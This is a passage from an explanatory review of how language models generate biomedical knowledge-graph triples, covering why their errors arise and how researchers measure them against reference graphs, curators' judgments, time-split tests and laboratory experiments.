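Even correct answers clustered around common names. All 39 correct answers for fumitremorgin C across the models named either Aspergillus or one of its species, Aspergillus fumigatus, although other fungi can make the compound. Frequency bias therefore lowers recall as well as precision. For ergosterol, BioGPT gave Aspergillus, while BioGPT-large often gave a more specific fungus, the medicinal mushroom Ganoderma lucidum. Wysocka and colleagues suggest that BioGPT-large retained more detail because it has more parameters.

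Frequent mentions of a compound don't guarantee a correct triple, though. Ergosterol is the subject of thousands of papers, but GPT-4 wrote about how fungi make it and how antifungal drugs target it instead of naming a fungus, probably because much of the literature covers those subjects. The important factor is how often the training text states the particular relation, and the number of papers that mention the compound is only a rough guide to that. PubMed is also only part of general models' training data. *When helpfulness backfires* measures exposure more directly by counting how often each drug's name occurs in four large collections of training text.

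Models can also confuse terms with similar spellings. Conidiogenone is a compound from fungi, and conidiation is the process by which many fungi produce spores. PubMed returned nine results for conidiogenone, 346 for conidiogenesis (another word for the process) and 6,047 for conidiation. GPT-4, ChatGPT and BioGPT-large consistently failed to recognise the compound, and models often described spore production instead. Models process words as fragments, and these three words start with the same letters, so a model trained on few mentions of the compound may continue as if the text were about the process. The two are related, because conidiogenone can trigger spore production, but describing the process does not identify the fungus that makes the compound.

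Verrucarin A comes from the fungus Albifimbria verrucaria, formerly Myrothecium verrucaria. The Llama 2 models answered "Verrucaria" in four or five of eleven prompts, depending on their size. Verrucaria is an unrelated genus, so software would match the answer to an entry in a list of fungi and store a false triple.

Guessing from names often works, which may be why models do it. Chemists frequently name a compound after the organism it comes from, as with penicillin and Penicillium. Chloromonilicin's name likewise points to its source, Monilinia fructicola, but BioGPT-large attributed the compound to Streptomyces, a genus known for producing many antibiotics.

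The same biases could affect triples about treatments. Corticosteroids appear in papers on many inflammatory diseases, so a model asked how to treat a rare one may name them whether or not they help. A model could also attribute facts about one drug to another with a similar name, such as the antihistamine hydroxyzine and the blood-pressure drug hydralazine.

### What the triple format leaves out

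A triple can also be misleading when the model has learned the fact correctly. Consider this sentence about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure:

> In women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, aspirin at 81 mg a day, started between 12 and 16 weeks of pregnancy, may reduce the chance of developing it.

As a triple, it might become "aspirin, prevents, pre-eclampsia", which loses most of the medical content:

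| Qualifier | In the sentence | What the triple suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Population | women at high risk | anyone who is pregnant |
| Dose | 81 mg a day | any dose |
| Timing | started at 12 to 16 weeks | any stage of pregnancy |
| Certainty | may | does |
| Size of effect | a lower chance | complete prevention |

These omissions matter because doctors generally advise against painkilling doses of aspirin late in pregnancy. Changing the relation to "reduces risk of" would correct the size of the effect but not restore the dose, timing or population.

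The triple format also hides a model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that a model's answer can express doubt through hedges, omitted details or questions. If the output says that a compound "may come from a species of Aspergillus", software that stores only a subject, a relation and an object will record "is produced by" and drop the "may". The format has no room for requests for more context, like those in GPT-4's output in the fungus test.

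An answer can be true and still omit too much. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,000 medical questions with true and false answers, treats incomplete information as one type of hallucination. Its example is the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. As a triple, "penicillin, kills, bacteria" is also too broad, because many bacteria are resistant to penicillin.

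Pandit and colleagues also found that false answers were harder to detect when they were closer in meaning to the true ones. Triples without their qualifiers may be hard to detect for the same reason. Both terms are right, and the relation holds for some patients at some doses. A reviewer who searches for aspirin and pre-eclampsia will find many papers that seem to support the triple.

Nobody appears to have measured how many generated biomedical triples are wrong only because they lack a qualifier. Qualifiers can also be lost when software extracts triples from text, because it keeps only three fields even if the source sentence states every condition. A stronger model would not solve this, but a graph with extra fields for dose, population and certainty could store the missing information. The model would then have to fill in those fields correctly too, and a prompt that requires a dose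 for every triple gives it another value to guess.

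## Correct facts that the ontology lacks

A generated triple can be missing from the reference graph for four reasons. In the small asthma graph, they look like this:

| Reason | Generated triple | Why the graph has no match |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated relation | omalizumab, treats, allergic asthma | Trials support it, but nobody has entered it |
| Unpublished relation | a real effect of a drug that nobody has reported | Curators have no publication to read |
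| Missed match | albuterol, treats, asthma | The graph has the fact under "salbutamol" |
| Fabricated triple | propranolol, treats, asthma | It is false |

Software that only looks for a match gets the same result for all four. A better list of synonyms can fix a missed match, and a literature search can confirm an uncurated relation. Confirming an unpublished relation requires new research or a time-split test.

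Fabricated identifiers can also hide a match between a proposed fact and the ontology. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* gives an example in which a model without access to an ontology listed features of bronchiectasis, a lung disease. The model returned HP:0031251, which in the Human Phenotype Ontology (a vocabulary of the signs and symptoms of disease) identifies an abnormal artery near the collarbone.

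### Students' ratings and matches in BIOS

Comparing a generated graph with a reference graph can be misleading, as the results of MedG–KRP show. This is the recursive method that prompts a model for causes and effects in two rounds and then checks every pair of concepts. Rosenbaum and colleagues used it to build graphs for twenty conditions, from common ones like asthma and diabetes to rare ones like Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. They built 60 graphs in total, one per condition with each of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and PalmyraMed-70B, a version of Llama trained further on medicine.

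Each expansion prompt included the current graph so that the model could reuse existing names. The prompts in both steps asked only for direct causes and told the model to reason counterfactually, by asking whether the effect would still occur without the cause.

Three medical students then rated each graph from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness. Software also compared the edges with BIOS, a large biomedical graph that its developers built mainly by automated text processing. These are the averages over the twenty conditions:

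| Model | Accuracy rating | Comprehensiveness rating | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.28 | 3.00 | 20.1% | 1.2% |
| PalmyraMed | 3.13 | 2.97 | 24.3% | 3.3% |

The students' accuracy ratings and measured precision ranked the models in opposite orders. The disagreement was greatest for asthma. The students gave GPT-4's asthma graph 3.33 for accuracy and PalmyraMed's 2.33, but measured precision was 13.2% for GPT-4 and 52.7% for PalmyraMed.

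The ratings are a rough measure. One number covers a whole graph of about 80 edges, so a rating of 3, "mostly accurate", does not give the share of correct triples. The students also disagreed. Their accuracy scores for PalmyraMed's graph of achalasia, a disorder of the gullet, were 4, 1 and 3. GPT-4 had the higher accuracy rating for twelve conditions and PalmyraMed for seven, with one tie. GPT-4's average was 0.23 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.52, so its lead could be due to chance.

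The comparison with BIOS has more serious problems. For each concept, software retrieved the five BIOS entries with the most similar names, and GPT-4 chose the one with the same meaning, if there was one. An edge then counted as a match if BIOS had a path of length seven or less between its two concepts. This length probably counts concepts rather than steps, because Rosenbaum and colleagues say that the limit allows five concepts in between, which would make six steps. They wanted to accept correct links that BIOS records in several stages. However, they also treated every BIOS edge as running both ways, accepted any type of relation along the path, and left out all "is a" edges.

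Under these rules, the small asthma graph would support the nonsensical triple "wheezing, causes, propranolol", because a path runs from wheezing through asthma, salbutamol and the beta-2 receptor to propranolol. The much more reasonable triple "immunoglobulin E, causes, asthma" would fail, because the only path between the two uses the edge "allergic asthma, is a, asthma".

The scores were low despite this loose matching, which suggests that many edges could not have matched. If BIOS had no equivalent for a concept, all of that concept's edges counted as misses, and leaving out "is a" edges made some BIOS concepts unreachable. The three Parkinson's disease graphs had 284 edges in total, with measured precision of 3.6%, 0% and 2.7%. The students rated all three graphs at least 3 for accuracy, so it is unlikely that nearly all of those edges were false.

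Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that PalmyraMed did best because its developers trained it on sources similar to those behind BIOS, so more of its names had equivalents there. The matching rules probably helped too. The students found that PalmyraMed often confused direct causes with indirect ones, and a rule that accepts long paths does not penalise this. About 21% of its edges also had a matching edge in the opposite direction, compared with 7% for GPT-4. If a model writes both "asthma causes wheezing" and "wheezing causes asthma", a comparison that ignores direction counts two matches.

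PalmyraMed's lead in recall comes almost entirely from its heart attack graph, which scored 39.3%, while its other nineteen graphs averaged 1.5%. Recall was bound to be low for every model, because the calculation divides by all the BIOS edges that touch any concept in the generated graph. For GPT-4's asthma graph, there were about 2,600 such edges, estimated from the published figures, so recall would have been about 4% even if all 98 generated edges had matched.

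The precision figures also don't quite fit the published method. GPT-4's HIV graph has 55 edges, so 19 matches would give 34.5% and 20 would give 36.4%, but the reported figure is 35.3%. The software may have left some edges out of the total instead of counting them as misses, perhaps those whose concepts had no equivalent in BIOS.

Rosenbaum and colleagues expect that precision would have been higher if an expert had scored every edge, but the study did not include this check.

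### How coverage affects measured precision

A short calculation shows why measured precision cannot answer the question by itself. Suppose a model proposes N triples with precision p, so Np of them are true. If the reference graph holds a share c of those true triples, software finds about Npc matches. Dividing by N gives:

measured precision ≈ p × c

This assumes that false triples never match and that the software recognises every true triple that is in the graph. If the software misses some because their names differ, the effect is the same as lowering c.

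A measured precision of 16%, close to GPT-4's score, could therefore describe two very different situations. For 100 proposed triples:

| | Accurate model, sparse graph | Inaccurate model, fuller graph |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (p) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of true triples in the graph (c) | 20% | 80% |
| Matched | 16 | 16 |
| Unmatched but true | 64 | 4 |
| Unmatched and false | 20 | 80 |
| True share of the unmatched triples | 76% | 5% |

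The last row is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). A curator reading the unmatched triples would find about three in four to be true with the accurate model, and about one in twenty with the inaccurate model.

Under the same formula, a less accurate model can rank first. A model with 60% precision and 40% coverage would have a measured precision of 24%, while one with 80% precision and 20% coverage would have only 16%. Those scores are almost the same as PalmyraMed's and GPT-4's, although nobody knows the real values of p and c for either model.

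Coverage, c, depends on the model as well as the graph. A model that repeats textbook facts will have a high c, because curators tend to enter such facts first. If a researcher asks for less familiar facts, c falls, and so does measured precision, even if the triples are just as accurate. A curator who chose prompts by measured precision would therefore favour prompts that add the least to the graph.

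To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to judge a random sample of the unmatched triples. If m is measured precision and s is the share of the sample that is true, then, assuming the matched triples are also true:

p ≈ m + (1 − m)s

In a sample of 50, the accurate model would have about 38 true triples and the inaccurate one about two. With 38 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for s is roughly 63% to 86%, which puts overall precision between 69% and 88%. This range is wide, but 50 triples are more than enough to rule out a precision of 20%.

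### Checking a sample of unmatched triples

Researchers first tried this on general knowledge. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) sampled 50 confident predictions of facts missing from Wikidata for each of seven relations. Crowd workers sorted the 350 predictions into true, plausible, unknown, implausible and false, and the researchers labelled them separately, with links to evidence. The "unknown" option stops a failed search from counting as proof that a triple is false.

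In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision if software kept only the model's most confident predictions. They still did not find the results of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fully convincing.

The best medical evidence concerns rare diseases. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the main clinical features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases from memory. They matched the features to the Human Phenotype Ontology and compared them with two sets of curated annotations. One set came from Orphanet, a European rare-disease database. The other came from the ontology's own project and covers diseases listed in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders.

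The overlap was small, with a median Jaccard index below 0.10 for all six models. The models did better on genes, with Claude 3.7 recalling a median of 64% of the known causal genes and GPT-4o 61%. Gene names are more standardised than descriptions of symptoms, so the models probably saw them in a more consistent form during training.

Groza and colleagues then reviewed 130 unmatched disease–feature pairs by hand, a tenth of a larger set from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The pairs concerned genetic diseases, and each feature belonged to a broad category, such as digestive or respiratory problems, for which Orphanet had no entry for that disease. The researchers chose these because they expected them to include more hallucinations than usual. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

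| Result of the review | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In neither database, but supported by published evidence | 55 | 42.3% |
| Already in OMIM | 35 | 27.0% |
| Invalid | 40 | 30.7% |

A comparison with Orphanet alone would have counted all 130 as errors, although 69% had support elsewhere. The 35 already in OMIM, including short stature in coxopodopatellar syndrome (a bone disorder), were new only relative to Orphanet. The 55 in the first row were uncurated relations, including nephronophthisis (a kidney disease) in people with cranioectodermal dysplasia and limbs of unequal length in Maffucci syndrome.

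Some of the 55 may be wrong, because the evidence came from case reports and a patient may have had the feature for a reason other than the disease. On the other hand, some of the 40 "invalid" pairs involved features that the disease can cause indirectly, such as respiratory distress in COFS syndrome, a severe inherited disorder of the brain and eyes. The 69% is not an estimate for unmatched triples in general, because the sample came from only the two strongest models and one kind of gap.

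An automated check gave much less favourable results. Three small models voted on whether each PubMed abstract described the new feature as part of the disease. For the median disease, they found support for none of the new features. One likely reason is that case reports often describe individual features only in the full text. A triple with no support in abstracts may therefore still be an uncurated relation.

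Groza and colleagues also tested whether the generated features were useful in LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diagnoses by comparing a patient's features with those recorded for each disease. They replaced the program's disease records with the models' lists and ran it on more than 8,000 patient cases. Claude's list worked about as well as Orphanet's annotations but less well than the ontology project's own. Adding only the new features that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on slightly improved results with both curated sets, though the project's own annotations gained only about 0.5%.

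One proposal is to store unverified suggestions in a separate category, so that users can decide whether to include them. This would keep possible discoveries available without mixing them with curated facts. Some features that both models proposed had no support in either database or in any abstract. These could be unpublished relations, but two models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake.

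### Facts in drug leaflets

Some facts are missing from medical graphs because the builders never meant to include them. Drug leaflets, for instance, explain how to store an inhaler and what a tablet looks like. In *MEDAKA*, Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025) built a graph of 466,359 triples from about 13,000 leaflets published by Ireland's medicines regulator.

Llama 3.3 70B extracted triples from the text of each leaflet, rather than generating them from memory. It did this five times per leaflet, and software kept the triples that appeared in at least three of the five outputs. People then checked 3,549 of these triples against the leaflets and found 96.6% correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong. They also searched ten leaflets for omissions and found that the model had extracted 87.2% of the relations.

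Sengupta and colleagues compared the kinds of information in MEDAKA with those in several other resources. These include SIDER, a database of side effects taken from drug labels, and FAERS, the US regulator's collection of reports of suspected side effects.

| Information | SIDER | FAERS | MEDAKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | yes | yes | yes |
| Active ingredients | no | yes | yes |
| Dosage | no | yes | yes |
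| Contraindications | no | no | yes |
| Warnings | no | no | yes |
| Inactive ingredients | no | no | yes |
| Storage, colour and shape | no | no | yes |

The text also names DrugBank, a large drug database, as part of the comparison, but the published table has no column for it, so no DrugBank result is available. The table also lists PrimeKG as having no contraindications, although PrimeKG has a separate type of edge for them.

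The comparison covers kinds of information, not individual triples, so it doesn't show, for example, how many of MEDAKA's side effects are missing from SIDER. Finding out would require matching the names in the two resources, and the only standardisation Sengupta and colleagues describe is converting the text to lower case.

Even so, MEDAKA shows that some gaps can be filled without relying on a model's memory. The regulator has already approved the leaflets, and each triple can link to the leaflet it came from.

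### What curators accepted

Most published acceptance rates for the main ontologies come from extraction or from tasks narrower than open-ended generation. For the Gene Ontology, *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reads papers about microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes. QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, answers the yes-or-no questions in the curators' flowchart, records its reasoning and selects the passage that supports each answer. The answers lead to one of three Gene Ontology terms.

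The system processed 6,996 papers in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them, about as many as curators had made for microRNAs in a decade. Curators reviewed the results for 60 papers and judged 52 annotations correct, or 87%. They also checked some papers that already had annotations:

| Papers | Matched the existing annotation | Correct according to curators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated 2015–2021 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
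| Annotated 2022–2025 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Not previously annotated | – | 52 of 60 |

On the ten older papers, precision measured against the reference graph was 30%, but actual precision was 90%. The Gene Ontology had introduced a more specific term in late 2021, so many older annotations used a term that curators would no longer choose. Ten papers are too few for an exact estimate, but the example shows that a mismatch can mean the reference graph needs updating.

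Accuracy also varied by term. Among the new papers, curators accepted 39 of 42 annotations for silencing by breaking down messenger RNA, but only 5 of 10 for silencing by blocking protein production. The model often matched a conclusion to the wrong experiment.

Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, came closer to generation from memory. They gave GPT-4 the names and definitions of terms recently added to ten ontologies, including the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology, with similar existing terms as examples, and asked it to supply the new terms' relations. Of its "is a" relations, 89.4% matched the ontology, as did 80.2% of all its relations. These figures are precisions, not acceptance rates. The researchers say that unmatched relations were often valid alternatives,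 but they don't report how many.

In a blind review, human reviewers gave GPT-4's definitions an average of 3.97 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.33 for definitions by human editors. The gap was widest among reviewers who felt most confident about the subject, and there was no gap among the least confident. An acceptance rate therefore depends partly on who reviews the proposals. A curator unfamiliar with a rare disease may approve a plausible triple that a specialist would reject.

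For SNOMED CT, researchers have mostly looked for missing "is a" relations. One team trained eight language models to recognise such relations and applied them where the structure of the hierarchy suggested one was missing. All eight models agreed on 678 candidates, and an expert accepted 93 of 100 chosen at random. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* describes a method based on rules about names and definitions. Experts accepted 118 of 150 of its candidates, or 79%. The samples differ, so the language models may not account for all of the first method's higher acceptance rate.

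These rates probably would not carry over to relations such as "treats", because the names alone are often enough to identify an "is a" relation. For example, one of the accepted relations placed a cancer of the tonsillar pillar under the same cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat that contains the tonsils. But the names "propranolol" and "asthma" are not enough to tell whether the drug treats the disease.

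New concepts are harder to assess than new relations. In *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT*, software combined existing definitions into 23,031 possible concepts, and a language model named them. The researchers confirmed 2,312 of these (10%) in the UMLS, PubMed or a later release of SNOMED CT. Many of the other 90% could still be sensible concepts that nobody had needed to name.

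Other projects report how much they added but not how much they rejected. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) reports that editors of the Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types, had merged 73 sets of changes written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool. Copilot was mostly making changes that people had already specified in detail, so the number is little evidence of its ability to propose facts. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* describes software that uses Human Phenotype Ontology terms to draft annotations from abstracts. Its developers found that it sped up their work, but they give no acceptance rate and say that experts still have to review everything.

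No published study appears to report what share of the triples that models generate from memory are accepted by the editors of SNOMED CT, the Gene Ontology or the Human Phenotype Ontology. The closest equivalent is the review of 130 pairs by Groza and colleagues, but they judged the pairs themselves.

One study of enzymes shows why such a figure is needed. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study used deep learning, though not a language model that writes text, to predict the functions of 295 supposedly uncharacterised enzymes in *E. coli*. Other experts later found that about 30% of the predicted functions were already in UniProt, the main protein database, and could refute another 60%. At most about 10% could have been both new and correct.

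Wood and colleagues recommend that databases record rejected suggestions and sort the accepted ones into those already annotated, those newly identified and those previously unknown. The Gene Ontology already requires a trained curator to review any annotation that AI derives from a publication, so its curators could collect this information during their normal work.

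## Relations that nobody has yet published

A language model can find an unpublished relation only by a lucky guess or by combining published facts. Scientists began combining facts in this way long before language models existed, in a field called literature-based discovery.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of papers that almost never cited each other. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and reduces the tightening of blood vessels. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small arteries in the fingers and toes close up, reported that many patients have unusually viscous blood and sticky platelets. Swanson found no paper that connected the two, so he proposed the connection himself:

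| Status | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | fish oil | lowers | blood viscosity |
| Published | high blood viscosity | worsens | Raynaud's syndrome |
| Proposed | fish oil | treats | Raynaud's syndrome |

Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested the idea in a small trial published in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people with primary Raynaud's, but not for those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

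The two published triples do not prove the third, since fish oil might change viscosity too little to matter. Software must also take into account what each relation means. If it only checked for a shared receptor, it would wrongly propose propranolol as an asthma treatment.

Some shared terms are too general to be informative. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for systems that propose biomedical relations, Tyagin and Safro (2023) examined a graph that software had extracted from PubMed abstracts. Its best-connected node was "Patients", with 81,631 links. A path through that node joins almost any drug to almost any disease.

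A language model trained on both of Swanson's groups of papers might connect fish oil to Raynaud's without following an explicit path, because it has learned to associate both with platelets and blood flow. Asking a current model about fish oil would not test this, because authors have retold the case so often that the model could repeat it. Tyagin and Safro make the same objection to studies in which a system "rediscovers" an old finding after training on papers that contain it.

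In *CancerGPT for few shot drug pair synergy prediction*, GPT-3 correctly predicted that two experimental drugs, AZD4877 and AZD1208, would reinforce each other against a line of bladder cancer cells. The researchers compared the model's explanation with the literature and found that most of its arguments were accurate and two had no support. They conclude that GPT-3 inferred the effect from separate facts. However, it wrote the explanation after the prediction, so it may have reached the answer another way. The researchers also checked only one prediction, which they picked from the correct ones.

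### What link prediction does differently

Link prediction methods can score every pair of nodes in a graph. If fish oil shares many neighbours with drugs that already have an edge to Raynaud's syndrome, a method may give "fish oil, treats, Raynaud's syndrome" a high score, but usually without an explanation.

A language model can state its reasoning and use facts that are not in any graph. But the reasoning may be fabricated, and the model covers only the pairs of entities that it happens to generate or that somebody asks about.

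### How a time-split test works

Both kinds of method can take the same test:

1. Researchers choose a cutoff date.
2. They train the model only on material from before that date.
3. They collect relations first published afterwards and remove any that appeared earlier.
4. They add false candidates, usually by replacing one term in each true relation.
5. The model scores or judges all the candidates.
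6. Researchers measure how well it separates the later discoveries from the false candidates.

In their main test, Tyagin and Safro trained several link prediction methods on PubMed abstracts from before 2016. They took the later discoveries from eight curated databases and dated each pair by the abstracts that mention both terms. For every true pair, they made ten false ones by replacing one term with a random term of the same type.

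They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random true pair gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results for pairs that first appeared between 2016 and 2022:

| Type of pair | AGATHA | DistMult | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemical–chemical | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| disease–chemical | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.566 |
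| disease–gene | 0.680 | 0.678 | 0.526 |
| gene–gene | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.527 |

AGATHA, an earlier system from Safro's group, trains a neural network on a graph built from abstracts. DistMult, like TransE, represents entities and relations as vectors. TransE did poorly partly because it had no information about entity types. When Tyagin and Safro added labels for whether each entity was a gene, a disease or something else, its overall AUC rose from 0.549 to 0.678.

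The methods tended to do worse on more important discoveries, as judged by later citations and similar measures. A high average score can therefore come mostly from minor findings.

The source of the test pairs matters even more, because a system that learns from abstracts scores best on test pairs that also come from abstracts. AGATHA scored 0.886 on pairs that software had extracted from abstracts and 0.715 on pairs from the curated databases. On curated pairs whose terms never appeared together in an abstract, it scored only 0.579.

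### How the answers leak

A time-split test fails if the model has already seen the answers, which can happen in several ways:

| Leak | How the answer reaches the model | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Authors post a finding online months before the journal publishes it | Date each relation by its earliest public version |
| Reviews | A review from before the cutoff suggests the relation as an idea worth testing | Search older papers for the idea as well as the result |
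| Unclear training cutoffs | A developer states one date, but later rounds of training add newer text | Leave a long gap after the stated date, or train a model from scratch |
| Web search | The model finds the later paper, or a page that describes it | Restrict searches to a fixed set of older documents |

A date filter on a search engine is not enough to stop the last of these leaks, because a web page can keep its original date after its owner adds new material.

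Even without leaks, a model can lose marks for accepting a true relation that nobody has found yet. The test also counts as true whatever researchers later publish, although some published findings turn out to be wrong.

### BioGPT's answers in Dyport

Tyagin and Safro also tried a version of BioGPT that its developers had fine-tuned to answer research questions with yes, no or maybe. They asked it "Is there a relationship between term 1 and term 2?" for equal numbers of true and false pairs. The model takes an abstract with each question, so they supplied UMLS definitions of the two terms instead.

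For about 40% of the questions, the model answered "maybe" or gave both "yes" and "no". Most of its confident answers were "yes", including many about false pairs. Tyagin and Safro judged the model unusable for discovery.

The test did not suit BioGPT. Definitions contain no experimental results, and BioGPT's extra training used PubMedQA, where the answer to more than half of the expert-labelled questions is yes. "Is there a relationship" is also so vague that yes is a defensible answer for many pairs. These problems may explain the result, but they don't make the answers more useful to a curator. Newer models would probably do better, and a more specific question, such as whether a drug treats a disease, would be a fairer test of them.

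### Why rare discoveries lower precision

Precision drops when most candidates are false, and in a search for discoveries nearly all of them are. Suppose a model accepts 90% of true pairs and 30% of false ones. With r false pairs for every true one, its precision is:

precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3r)

| False pairs per true pair | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

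Real searches can involve tens of thousands of pairs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes using Google's Co-Scientist system to look for new uses of 2,300 approved drugs against 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. If about one pair in a thousand were true, the model in the table would accept 70 true pairs and more than 23,000 false ones. To reach even 50% precision, it would have to accept no more than 0.09% of the false pairs.

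Researchers can instead rank the candidates and test only the top few, but an AUC does not show how well this would work, because it stays the same however many false pairs there are. AGATHA's AUC for diseases and chemicals is 0.876, which means that if a list contains one true pair and a thousand false ones like those in the test, an average of 124 false pairs will rank above the true one. A laboratory that can test ten candidates needs to know the precision of the first ten.

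### Predicting the findings of later papers

Other researchers have asked language models to write whole hypotheses and compared them with later papers. In *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to turn papers into pairs of background and hypothesis texts. They made 2,700 pairs from papers published before 2023 and 200 from papers published in August 2023. The tested models had finished training by March 2023. Each model wrote a hypothesis from each background, and software scored it by how many words and phrases it shared with the original.

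Models generally scored higher on the August papers than on the older ones, some of which they had probably seen in training. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task is too complex for models to make good use of what they have memorised. The two sets of papers may also have differed in difficulty or wording. Some of the August papers could have been online as preprints before March, and a background written from a finished paper can hint at its findings.

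Shared wording is a poor measure of whether a relation is correct, because "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

Human reviewers also rated some of the hypotheses from 0 to 3. Giving GPT-3.5-turbo five similar examples first lowered its average for novelty from 1.54 to 1.31 but raised its average for verifiability, or how easily researchers could test the idea, from 2.08 to 2.62. Qi and colleagues call this a trade-off, but Llama 2 70B improved on both measures when given five random examples. A smaller model they had trained on the older pairs scored only 0.85 for novelty. The novelty ratings reflect how new an idea seemed to a reader and don't show whether it was true.

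*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which copies of a language model take different roles. Some search PubMed and PrimeKG, others write a hypothesis, and others criticise and revise it. One time-split test used 134 of the August 2023 papers, a model with a cutoff of September 2021 and a PubMed search limited to papers up to December 2022. The test papers are comfortably later than both cutoffs.

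The resulting hypotheses had a median similarity of 0.68 to the real ones, compared with 0.34 between real hypotheses on unrelated topics. This comparison mostly shows that the system stayed on topic, because a hypothesis with the right terms but the wrong relation could also score well above 0.34. A better control would be the similarity between each real hypothesis and a version of it with the relation reversed.

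Ke and colleagues' other test used 300 pairs of genes, diseases and chemicals. The system wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and another model judged whether it implied a positive or a negative relation:

| Type of pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| chemical–gene | 90% |
| gene–gene | 83% |
| disease–gene | 82% |

The test included no unrelated pairs, so the system only had to get the direction right. A system that invented a relation for every unrelated pair would score just as well on this test, even though most pairs in a search for discoveries are unrelated.

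The dates are also less clear than in the other test. Ke and colleagues say the pairs came from papers published "after 2024", and the system could search PubMed up to December 2024. If the pairs include findings from 2024, the system could have looked some of them up. Ke and colleagues acknowledge the general risk of leakage. They did no laboratory experiments.

### Laboratory tests

Only an experiment can show whether a new proposal is true. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, tested pairs of drugs that GPT-4 proposed for breast cancer. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, used an earlier version of Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring.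 All the experiments used cells or miniature tissues grown in a laboratory.

| Test | Proposed | Tested | Positive result | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, first round | 12 drug pairs | 12 | 5, of which 3 beat both positive controls | known cancer drugs, drugs expected to do nothing, non-cancerous breast cells |
| Breast cancer, second round | 4 drug pairs | 4 | 3 | non-cancerous breast cells |
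| Leukaemia, earlier evidence allowed | 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 | 3 | non-leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence allowed | a ranked list | 3 | 1 | non-leukaemia cells |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 top-ranked ideas | 3 drug targets | 2 | untreated tissue, drugs known to work, two targets chosen by a scientist |

### GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for affordable pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a standard line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They scored each pair by how much more it inhibited the cancer cells than the better of its two drugs did alone.

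| Pair | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| itraconazole and atenolol | proposed | 4.83 |
| simvastatin and disulfiram | proposed | 3.29 |
| dipyridamole and mebendazole | proposed | 2.49 |
| doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | positive control | 1.02 |
| fulvestrant and palbociclib | positive control | −2.59 |
| allopurinol and omeprazole | negative control | −3.85 |
| atorvastatin and metronidazole | proposed | −4.84 |
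| diphenhydramine and cetirizine | negative control | −9.25 |

The positive controls were easy to beat. GPT-4 had chosen them itself, and one had a negative score. Cyclophosphamide was a poor choice for breast cells in a dish because it has little effect until liver enzymes convert it to its active form. Every pair in the table also scored between −10 and 10, a range that the scoring software's guidance describes as probably additive, meaning that the drugs don't clearly strengthen each other.

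Abdel-Rehim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and it proposed four more pairs. Three had positive scores, from 0.56 to 1.81. This round was easier because the model could recombine drugs that had already harmed the cancer cells. The researchers also retested three pairs from the first round, and all three stayed positive. They did not retest itraconazole and atenolol, the pair with the highest score.

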